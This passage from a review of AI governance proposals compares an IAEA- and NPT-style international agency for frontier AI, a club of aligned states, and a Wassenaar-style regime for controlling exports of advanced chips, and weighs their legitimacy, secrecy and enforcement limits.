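*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes the agency and chip agreement as a pair, modelled on the IAEA and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that reinforced it about a decade later. An international agency would be more independent than national regulators, but it would also have access to more secrets. The nuclear precedent is of limited help because inspectors under that treaty verify the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons, whereas the states that most need inspecting for frontier AI are those with the most advanced technology. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

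A club of aligned states could start quickly and share sensitive information more freely. Trager and colleagues warn that such a club would have less legitimacy among outsiders, who would be less likely to follow its standards. They think a club with strict rules could exist alongside a looser global scheme.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favors building on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states agree on lists of sensitive goods and enforce the controls themselves. An international council would set the limits for chips and decide which buyers could have them and how many. Only the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would need to cooperate, so this regime is probably the easiest to start. But unless the council attached safety conditions to its export approvals, it would control who could train a frontier model without requiring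 them to do it safely.
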